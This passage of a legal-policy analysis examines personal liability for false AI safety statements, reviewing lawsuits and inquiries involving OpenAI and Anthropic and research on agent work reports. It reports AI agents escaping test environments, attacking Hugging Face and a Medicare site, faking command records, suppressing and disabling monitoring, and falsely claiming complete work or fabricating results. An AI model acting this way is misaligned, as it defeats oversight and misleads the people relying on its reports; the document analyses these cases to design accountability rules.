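The regulator could also refuse leniency unless the company handed over the messages of everyone who approved the statement. The law could protect any engineer who had reported the gap in writing, which would give junior staff a reason to keep records.

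A named signer may also feel more responsible for what a report says. Arlen and Kornhauser cite studies in which people felt less guilt or shame about a harmful decision when they shared responsibility for it. If six people approve a model report, each can assume that one of the others checked the tests.

### Qualified people may refuse safety jobs

The nuclear industry raised this objection, and company lawyers make a similar point about boards. *DE Court Provides Important Guidance on Indemnification of Directors and Officers* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2012) says people are "understandably reluctant" to become directors or officers of listed companies without protection for their personal assets.

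How serious this is depends mostly on how often regulators punish innocent people. If an honest head of safety had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of being wrongly barred, and the bar would cost them $3 million, the expected loss would be $3,000 a year, which a small pay rise could cover. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $30,000, and a cautious person would want much more than that to accept the risk of ruin.

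Polinsky and Shavell recognised that legal mistakes weaken the case for punishing employees, who may become too cautious or avoid useful work. They still preferred to punish staff for negligence, because a clear standard gives people a strong reason to meet it. This works when people know the standard, as drivers know the speed limit, but AI evaluators have few settled standards and would have to guess what a court might later call reasonable. Punishing only staff who knew a statement was false would reassure honest job candidates, though it would also leave careless staff unpunished.

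Except in emergencies, a regulator could hold the hearing before a ban takes effect, so that nobody is banned for years, as Geisen was, before the case against them fails. The company could pay for the employee's defence and recover the money if the employee turned out to have lied.

### Signing may become a ritual

*Organizational Misconduct*, a law article, argues that if courts reward companies for having compliance systems but can't tell whether the systems work, companies will build "largely cosmetic" ones. Signed statements carry the same risk, because signing takes little effort and the evidence that it makes statements more accurate is mixed.

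An item-by-item form, like the sub-certification suggested earlier, would make it harder to sign without checking, because the signer would have to look at the logs or invent answers. The regulator would have to check some of the answers. If it compared one in five reports, chosen at random, with the logs, a signer who made a false entry would face at least a 20 per cent chance of discovery.

### Who argues for personal liability in AI

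Giorgos Tsetis argued in Fortune on October 17, 2026 that leaders should face consequences if they knowingly release seriously risky systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He wrote in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026): "Responsibility that stops at the corporate entity isn't responsibility. It's an expense." He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Tsetis co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, xAI, the computing company Positron AI and the science company Lila.

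Tsetis says that personal responsibility at Nutrafol made him look for risks that weren't on the checklist and made sure problems reached him early. This is one successful founder's recollection, and he may have been working under a stricter rule than the one he proposes. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), cases about drugs and food, the US Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they knew of the violation. An executive under that rule has more reason to look for problems than one who is liable only for known risks.

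The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes personal certification, independent audits and an oversight body. Outside AI, the law professor Steinbuch argued in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior* (2012) that holding only the company liable is inefficient when it knowingly or recklessly sells excessively dangerous products.

Senator Chris Murphy said his bill with Josh Hawley would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or "face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill covers hacking by AI agents, not false statements.

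Others would put the liability on companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make AI companies strictly liable, partly because victims can't see the design and safety decisions they would need as evidence of negligence. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new crime, which a company would commit if its AI system caused serious harm and it couldn't prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. He doesn't object to personal liability in principle, since as a policy adviser in Australia he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws under which officers can go to prison for up to 25 years.

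*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a more direct reason to focus on the company, which is that often no individual intends or foresees the harm an AI agent causes. This is a good argument about accidents but a weaker one about false statements, because somebody at the company often knows the truth, as the engineer does in the invented case.

Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify AI developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Lawmakers could adopt this and still punish an employee who knowingly lied to the certifying body. They would have good reason to, since a developer could otherwise gain legal protection with false test results.

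## Disputed safety statements by AI companies

No court has found that anyone in the disputes below knowingly made a false statement about AI safety. Most of the disputes involve OpenAI, partly because a trial, a state lawsuit and an Australian inquiry have revealed much of what happened inside the company.

| Dispute | Kind | Has anyone identified a person who knew? | Would a personal rule apply? |
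|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman allegedly told a colleague, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model from a safety review. | False statement of fact | Yes, Altman, in the colleague's sworn testimony. He says he is honest. | Only if it covers statements inside the company |
| OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it kept its test agents under strict control, despite signs that some had escaped. | Misleading omission, or a false statement | No | Yes, if someone who made or approved the assurances knew about the escapes |
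| OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia that an agent had broken into a Medicare website. | Late disclosure | No. The security team had a record, but it isn't known who decided to wait. | Only if the law set a deadline and made someone responsible for meeting it |
| Anthropic finished a round of evaluations late in the first year of its policy. | Broken promise | No | Only if someone knowingly claimed full compliance |
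| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. | Openly changed policy | No | No |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its framework required. | Disputed interpretation | No | Only if someone at OpenAI believed the critics' reading was right |

### What Altman told colleagues and the board

OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he soon returned. Several of the people involved testified about his removal in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company went to trial.

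Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made the most specific allegation about safety. She testified in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

Records could show whether the lawyers had decided that the model did not need a review. They might not show what Altman believed, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers. A message from the lawyers telling him that the model needed a review, sent before he spoke to Murati, would be much better evidence than anyone's memory.

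Other witnesses made broader accusations. Helen Toner, a former director, said no single event had led to Altman's removal and described a pattern of behaviour related to his "honesty and candor" (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the board a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because, he said, he wanted to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

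Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and that there had been misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said he had not tried to deceive the board and wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations.

A regulator could do little with an alleged pattern of dishonesty, because to punish a misstatement it would need a particular statement, the facts that made it false, and evidence that the speaker knew those facts. Murati's allegation at least includes a particular statement. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the complaint that Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. That complaint is about a failure to disclose, so a rule would cover it only if Altman had a duty to tell the board.

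The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The lawsuit was about the for-profit conversion, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account is accurate.

Even if it is, most of the rules examined so far would not apply. The state AI laws target what a company says, and probably don't cover what one executive tells another. The nuclear rule covers false information given to the company, but only if it is material to the regulator, and no American regulator had to approve OpenAI's releases. A certification rule could have helped. If every release needed either a signed record of the safety review or a signed exemption from the lawyers, Murati would not have had to rely on Altman's word.

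### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as a high cybersecurity risk. For such models, the company's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken California's SB 53.

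OpenAI said the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI interprets the framework to mean that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

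OpenAI also said that its tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But the tests were proxies, because OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

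The two sides disagree about what the framework requires and about what the model can do. Both disagreements are harder to resolve than a dispute over whether a test was run. Under a rule that punishes only knowing falsehoods, an OpenAI employee would be liable only if they had privately accepted the critics' reading of the framework, or believed that the model was autonomous, and had still helped the company claim otherwise. An email from before the release saying "we need the misalignment safeguards for this one" would help show this, but no such email is known.

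OpenAI was open about its interpretation, which is evidence against an intent to deceive. But it published the clarification when it released the model, so no one outside the company could object beforehand. The Midas Project argues that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That seems right, and it would also have protected the staff, because an interpretation published months earlier is hard to dismiss as an excuse.

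In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release has become public since.

A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have reached the framework's highest cyber risk level, Critical. Calvin said the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. OpenAI first publicly classified a model as Critical on September 1, when it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating. If someone had to sign each model's classification and give reasons, investigators could at least see whether OpenAI had considered the higher level for the earlier model and why it had decided against it.

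### What OpenAI said about controlling its test agents

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

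Individual accountability depends heavily on whether staff ignored the signs of an escape or missed them. An employee who recognised an escape and then approved the assurance knew it was misleading, while one who missed the signs was negligent at most.

There is little public evidence about who at OpenAI knew of its agents' behaviour. Senator Josh Hawley, who is running his own inquiry, wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. He cited an assessment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at activity between July 7 and 13, although it noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards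 since May. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

To show that a particular person knew, investigators would need the monitoring alerts from May onwards, records of who opened them, and the dates of OpenAI's public assurances. An unopened alert would be evidence of poor monitoring, not of lying.

The records may also be wrong, because the agents tampered with some of them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked records of the commands an agent had run, though METR said the faking was small-scale. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A head of safety could therefore check the logs carefully, sign a certificate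 in good faith and still be wrong. Officers who certify company accounts face forged records too, but prosecutors can charge the person who forged them.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

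OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had briefed the office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state disputes the claim about severity, pointing to an incident in Australia. That claim would be hard to prove false because severity is partly a matter of opinion. If someone at OpenAI had deliberately given the state a count of 40 incidents, that would be much easier to prove.

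The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of California's unfair competition law. The state wants court orders, any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted the people who were misled instead.

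The complaint names no executive or engineer, but it lists 100 unnamed defendants, which lets the state add people or companies later. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

### Four weeks before OpenAI told Australia

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing old test runs, and its security team had documented it by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

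The email described the problem as a security vulnerability but disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI added that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Nobody has shown that any of this was false.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had waited to tell those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", and had learned it was better to tell them even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

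Allowing companies to submit information they acknowledge is incomplete, as the NRC does, would address Kwon's reason for waiting, because OpenAI could have sent a preliminary notice in August. A 72-hour deadline like the FRONTIER Act's, starting on August 12, would have expired on August 15.

A rule against false statements would not have helped, because OpenAI failed to report the incident at all. To hold a person responsible, the law would have to set a reporting deadline and either name who must meet it or punish anyone who knowingly caused the company to miss it. The security team's record shows that some employees knew about the incident, but not whether they asked for permission to report it. If they asked and a manager refused, that manager would be the obvious person to hold responsible.

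In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the incident. They show in detail how the email moved through the government, including when the minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told the country's AI Safety Institute. No comparable account of the four weeks inside OpenAI has become public.

The documents also show that OpenAI was not solely responsible for the delay in telling the public. On September 18, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister announced the breach later that month. A reporting rule should therefore set separate deadlines for telling the affected organisation and the public, since there can be good reasons to fix a weakness before announcing it.

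Australia is considering whether the breach broke its laws, and the government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who had trusted Anthropic more because of the old pledge had good reason to feel let down.

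But Anthropic published the new policy, so readers could see what it now promised. A rule against misstatements would apply only if the people who approved the original pledge had never intended to keep it, or the company had continued to advertise the pledge after dropping it. No evidence of either has emerged.

The late evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 are different because the company broke a promise that was still in force. But a rule holding individuals accountable could have applied only if an officer had knowingly certified full compliance that year and the lapse had been material.

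### Lawsuits and inquiries up to December 2026

Florida is trying to hold an AI executive personally liable without a new AI law. On June 1 it sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, over the dangers ChatGPT poses to users. The complaint has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants Altman held personally liable for harm caused by his "reckless and willful conduct". OpenAI said in a statement that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes and that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards (AM 920 The Answer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

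If the court lets the claims against Altman go ahead, other states may file similar ones. But the case is mainly about a consumer product, so it may not settle who is accountable for a false statement in a safety framework or model report.

Other authorities have concentrated on the companies:

- In June a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on its business practices and effects on users. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with them (Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).
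- In October eight states filed separate consumer-protection lawsuits. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.
- The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies. It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and reportedly plans to seek testimony from their top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).
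- Hawley's Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI 16 questions on September 9 and asked for answers by October 1. OpenAI responded publicly that it had investigated the Hugging Face incident extensively and published a detailed report (Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)).
- Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by August 24, and received some of them on August 31, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

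No settlement, penalty or published finding from these inquiries is publicly known. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said by October 1 whether it had found any violation.

The federal inquiries nonetheless increase the personal risk for anyone who lies from now on. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who corruptly hid an incident from the FTC could now face the same obstruction charge that Joe Sullivan faced at Uber. The general false-statements law could cover a knowingly false written answer to Hawley's subcommittee, even if the answer only repeated a claim from an old model report.

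Court cases may also produce better evidence. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that California's suit could produce a "fuller accounting" of events through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face. If OpenAI and California settle early, the public may never see who received which warning.

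### The disputes that never become public

This record includes only disputes that became public through leaks, lawsuits, watchdogs or the companies themselves, so it can't show how often AI companies make false safety statements or which company is the most honest.

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own disclosures. It told California about the 80 losses of control and Australia about the break-in. Kwon agreed at the Sydney inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed. The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its old records for similar incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. There may have been none, but the two companies' results are comparable only if both searched equally thoroughly.

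Watchdogs are limited in a different way, because they can usually check a company's statements only against public documents. The Midas Project could challenge GPT-5.3-Codex because it could compare the published framework with the published safety report. It could not have discovered that two of twelve tests never ran if the report said they all had. The public record therefore probably overrepresents arguments about wording compared with false statements about what happened inside a company. The invented case would be missing from this record unless the engineer, or someone else with access to the logs, spoke up.

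Speaking up can be risky. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project during its litigation with Musk. Johnston said OpenAI had demanded all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called the subpoena he received intimidation. Kwon denied this and said OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

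The accusers also have interests of their own. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Encode was defending a law it had helped write. Their allegations may still be true, but Musk and Encode had more reason to look for faults at OpenAI than at companies that faced no lawsuit.

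## The intent and records a personal duty would require

Suppose the engineer in the invented case does speak up, and an investigator obtains the logs and messages behind the false sentence about the twelve tests. They show the following:

- The engineer typed "complete" on the summary, knowing that two tests had not run and that the summary would feed into the model report. The engineer meant to run them the week after release.
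- The head of safety remembered two earlier summaries that had been wrong and suspected that this one might be too, but passed it on unchecked because the release was two days away.
- The chief executive had heard none of this and approved the report. Nobody at the company compared summaries with logs, and the chief executive had never asked whether anyone did.

If the missing tests were material and the law covers false information given to colleagues as well as to the public, then who is liable depends on the state of mind the law requires.

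| What the law punishes | Engineer | Head of safety | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge only | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Deliberate ignorance as well | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Recklessness as well | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Negligence as well | Liable | Liable | Probably liable, for never setting up a check |
| Actual knowledge only, but both senior people must certify what they checked | Liable | Liable if they certified a check they never made | Liable if they certified that they had asked about checks and they had not |

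A law limited to actual knowledge would punish only the engineer, who is the most junior of the three and had the least say over the release. Extending the law to deliberate ignorance would not change that result here, because the head of safety suspected that tests were missing but took no step to avoid confirming it. An instruction not to send the logs would have been such a step, and good evidence that the head of safety believed tests were missing.

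With a small change to the facts, a knowledge rule would hold nobody accountable. Suppose the company's project software had automatically marked the summary "complete" when the deadline passed. The engineer would have made no false statement and the two senior people still wouldn't have known, but the company would have published the same falsehood.

Recklessness is also hard to distinguish from negligence here, because the difference depends on whether the head of safety had the suspicion. Few people write down such a thought, so an investigator would more likely prove it from the two earlier corrections, if the head of safety had received and answered them.

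### What a duty to certify after reasonable inquiry changes

The last row of the table shows how a certificate can extend a knowledge rule to senior people. With a certificate, the regulator no longer has to prove that the head of safety knew two tests were missing. It can instead prove that the head of safety knew they had never opened the logs, which is easier because people nearly always know what they did.

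The certificate works only if it lists the steps the signer took. A head of safety who signs "I made a reasonable inquiry" can later argue that reading the summary seemed reasonable at the time. If the certificate instead says "I compared all twelve tests with the logs on March 3," the signer has much less room to argue, because they would have to make the comparison, admit that they hadn't, or lie.

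The two signers should not have to make the same inquiry. A chief executive can't be expected to interpret test logs, but can ask who compared them with the test plan, whether that person reported to the team under review, and what exceptions they found. Past errors should raise the standard of inquiry. A signer who has received two wrong summaries should have the third checked, even if nothing else looks odd.

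What counts as a reasonable inquiry also depends on how much work a check takes. Matching twelve test names to the logs might take an hour, so there is little excuse for skipping it. Deciding whether each test was a good measure of danger could take weeks, and experts might still disagree. A signer who did the first check and relied on colleagues for the second has probably made a reasonable inquiry, and one who was deceived by skilfully forged logs has done nothing wrong.

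### Choosing a state of mind for AI

Requiring actual knowledge protects people who make honest mistakes in a young science, but it also rewards executives for not being told about problems. A chief executive who signals that delays are unwelcome may never hear about a missing test, and is therefore less likely to be held liable.

Lawmakers have not settled on one standard. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, barred companies from "knowingly" making false statements in documents produced under the law, according to the National Law Review. She later signed an amendment that replaced this standard with California's test of good faith and reasonableness. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the signing date as March 27, 2026. The Hawley-Murphy bill, which concerns hacking rather than false statements, would go further. A developer could face criminal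 as well as civil liability for lacking reasonable safeguards if it "knew, or had reason to know" what its agent could do, MeriTalk reports. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, a standard that is easier to justify for a company, which can spread the cost, than for an evaluator, who could lose a career.

The danger of a low standard is clearest with judgements. Suppose the head of safety knew about the two missing tests, decided in good faith that the other ten covered the same ground, and said so in the report. An outside researcher later shows that the missing tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. Under a negligence rule, a court would have to decide what a reasonable evaluator would have done, with few shared standards to guide it and already knowing the outcome. Tsetis, who wants personal liability for AI executives, says they shouldn't be punished for every failure,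 because nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe.

The intent required should depend on the kind of statement. Somebody can look up whether a test ran, so it is fair to fine a person who recklessly signs a false statement about it. A statement that a model poses low risk should lead to personal liability only if the speaker didn't believe it or knowingly left out a result that undercut it.

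Forecasts need the same protection. If a safety team gives a 5 per cent chance that users will break a safeguard within a year, and users break it, the forecast may still have been sound, because such an event should happen about one time in twenty. If users broke 30 out of 100 safeguards given that same chance, the team's forecasts would be poorly calibrated, but that wouldn't prove that any one of them was a lie. A private message in which the forecaster put the chance at 30 per cent would prove that the 5 per cent forecast was a lie.

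An AI law should cover deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected that standard largely because of how its enforcement categories worked, a problem a new regulator would not have. The standard would rarely decide a case, but it would discourage managers from telling staff not to send them logs.

### The records that would prove or disprove knowledge

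Current AI laws require companies to keep little of this evidence. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that redacts a published framework or model report must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the section on these documents does not require it to keep test logs. New York's amended law has the same five-year rule for redacted material, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

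The first version of New York's act required more records. Developers had to keep their safety protocol, and every revision to it, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years (Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026)). They also had to keep information on specific tests and their results (Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*).

The most detailed list of records is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary European code for developers of general-purpose AI models. Signatories agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and incident records for at least five. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That requirement would have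 exposed the invented falsehood, because a test that never ran has no outputs to sample. But the code does not explicitly require companies to keep complete logs, which are stronger evidence than descriptions written by the people under investigation.

The table lists what a law on personal accountability would need. The proposed periods for keeping records are based on the European code, which uses ten years after release, and the first version of New York's law, which uses the period of deployment plus five years. For the records behind a particular statement, the five years would run from the day the company withdraws the statement, because a false report can stay online for years and American prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal crime.

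| Record | What it can prove | Who should keep it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework version in force | Which promises applied when testing began | Compliance office | Deployment plus five years |
| Test plan, with a dated copy from before testing | What "all planned tests" meant, and whether someone shortened the list later | Evaluation team; dated copy with internal audit | Ten years after release |
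| Test logs and model version records | Whether each test ran, when, and on which version | Infrastructure team, in storage the evaluators cannot alter | Ten years after release |
| Deviation notes | Who knew that a test was skipped, and the reason they gave | Evaluation team; copy to the head of safety | Ten years after release |
| Drafts and edits | Who wrote the false sentence, or deleted a qualification from it | Team that publishes the report | Withdrawal plus five years |
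| Sub-certifications | What each person told the signer | Compliance office | Withdrawal plus five years |
| Dissent | That someone gave a warning, and who received it | An office that does not answer to the signers | Withdrawal plus five years |
| Approvals | Who approved the text, and which attachments they received | Board secretary | Withdrawal plus five years |
| Corrections | When people learned the truth, and how quickly they acted | Compliance office, with a public log of changes | Withdrawal plus five years |

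In the invented case, the logs would prove that the sentence was false but would be little evidence of what anyone knew. A deviation note reading "tests 11 and 12 not run, no computing time", with the head of safety among the recipients, would be much stronger evidence, though the head of safety could still claim not to have read it. That claim would be very hard to defend if records showed that they had opened the note and then edited the paragraph about the tests.

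The same records can clear people. If the approval file shows that the chief executive received only the report and the summary, a prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge. If the engineer filed a deviation note and a manager later changed the summary to "complete", the edit history would protect the engineer.

SB 53 requires large developers to let certain staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. An anonymous warning can prove that the company was told, but it can't show that a particular executive read it unless the channel also records who received it. It also doesn't help the engineer who sent it prove that they spoke up, so the channel should give each sender a private receipt.

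### Deleted messages, legal privilege and trade secrets

A missing message may prove little, because companies routinely delete old messages and American litigants generally have to preserve them only once they expect a lawsuit. In federal civil cases, a judge can let jurors presume that lost electronic messages were damaging only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, but a conviction also requires proof of intent.

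A fixed retention period avoids much of this difficulty. If the law required companies to keep all messages about whether to release a model, the regulator could penalise a company for deleting them without having to prove what they said or why they disappeared. The law would also have to bar staff from discussing release decisions in apps that delete messages automatically. The penalty for missing records should fall on the company. A deleted chat should not be treated as proof that the head of safety lied, because the employer's settings may have deleted it.

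Legal privilege protects confidential conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice, but not the facts discussed. If the head of safety emails the company's lawyer to ask "Two tests didn't run; do we have to say so?", the company can probably withhold the email. An investigator can still obtain the test logs and ask the head of safety under oath what they knew, though someone who risks prosecution may refuse to answer. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary test summary does not normally make it privileged, and privilege doesn't cover advice that someone seeks in order to commit a fraud.

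The company usually controls attorney-client privilege, which can hurt an honest employee. A head of safety who published a statement because a lawyer had approved it may need the company's permission to show the lawyer's email in court, and a company looking for a scapegoat has little reason to give it. The law could require a company that blames an employee to release the legal advice the employee relied on.

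A company's need to keep trade secrets from competitors is a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. Under the European code, developers give the AI Office an unredacted report unless national security law requires redactions. A company may need to protect the contents of a biological-weapons test from both competitors and terrorists, but it does not need to conceal that it ran ten of twelve tests.

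### When AI agents ran the tests

An AI agent could now do the engineer's job in the invented case. It could run the tests, write the summary and draft the paragraph for the model report. If it skipped two tests and wrote "complete", no person would know. A law that requires actual knowledge would then hold nobody liable, however important the missing tests were.

Recent research suggests this is a realistic failure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve AI models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped the review, and counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete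 reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the gap.

Agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409, so fewer than half of their claims of full coverage were true. Agents that made the false claim missed 58 per cent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that covered every file.

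These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in ordinary work, because the researchers chose demanding jobs after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between software developers and agents, and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. Even that rate is far too high for a signer to rely on an agent's report without checking it.

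Neither experiment involved tests for dangerous capabilities. Studies of AI research agents are somewhat closer to that work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites one in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected. It also warns that most such findings rest on expert review or a single AI judge, with little checking of individual claims, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

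An agent's admission of failure seems much more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on software projects with the records of what they did. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In some of the false reports, the agent vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. Similarly, a model report could cite a test that was run on an earlier version of the model, and a signer who checked only that the test's name appears in the log could easily miss this.

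Delegating to more agents does not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, coverage improved, but agents still did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The head of safety did much the same by relaying the engineer's summary without verifying it.

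Findings like these affect what counts as recklessness. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's model reports now include scores for false claims of completion, and one OpenAI report lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours the company found in coding work. A head of safety whose company has published such a warning can hardly claim they were unaware that an agent's summary might be wrong.

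A human signer can honestly say that a record the agent couldn't edit shows twelve tests starting and finishing on the released version, and that a named person read some of the transcripts. If the agent looked for a dangerous ability and found nothing, the signer still can't say that the model lacks it. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that attacks itself can find only the kinds of failure it is able to generate.

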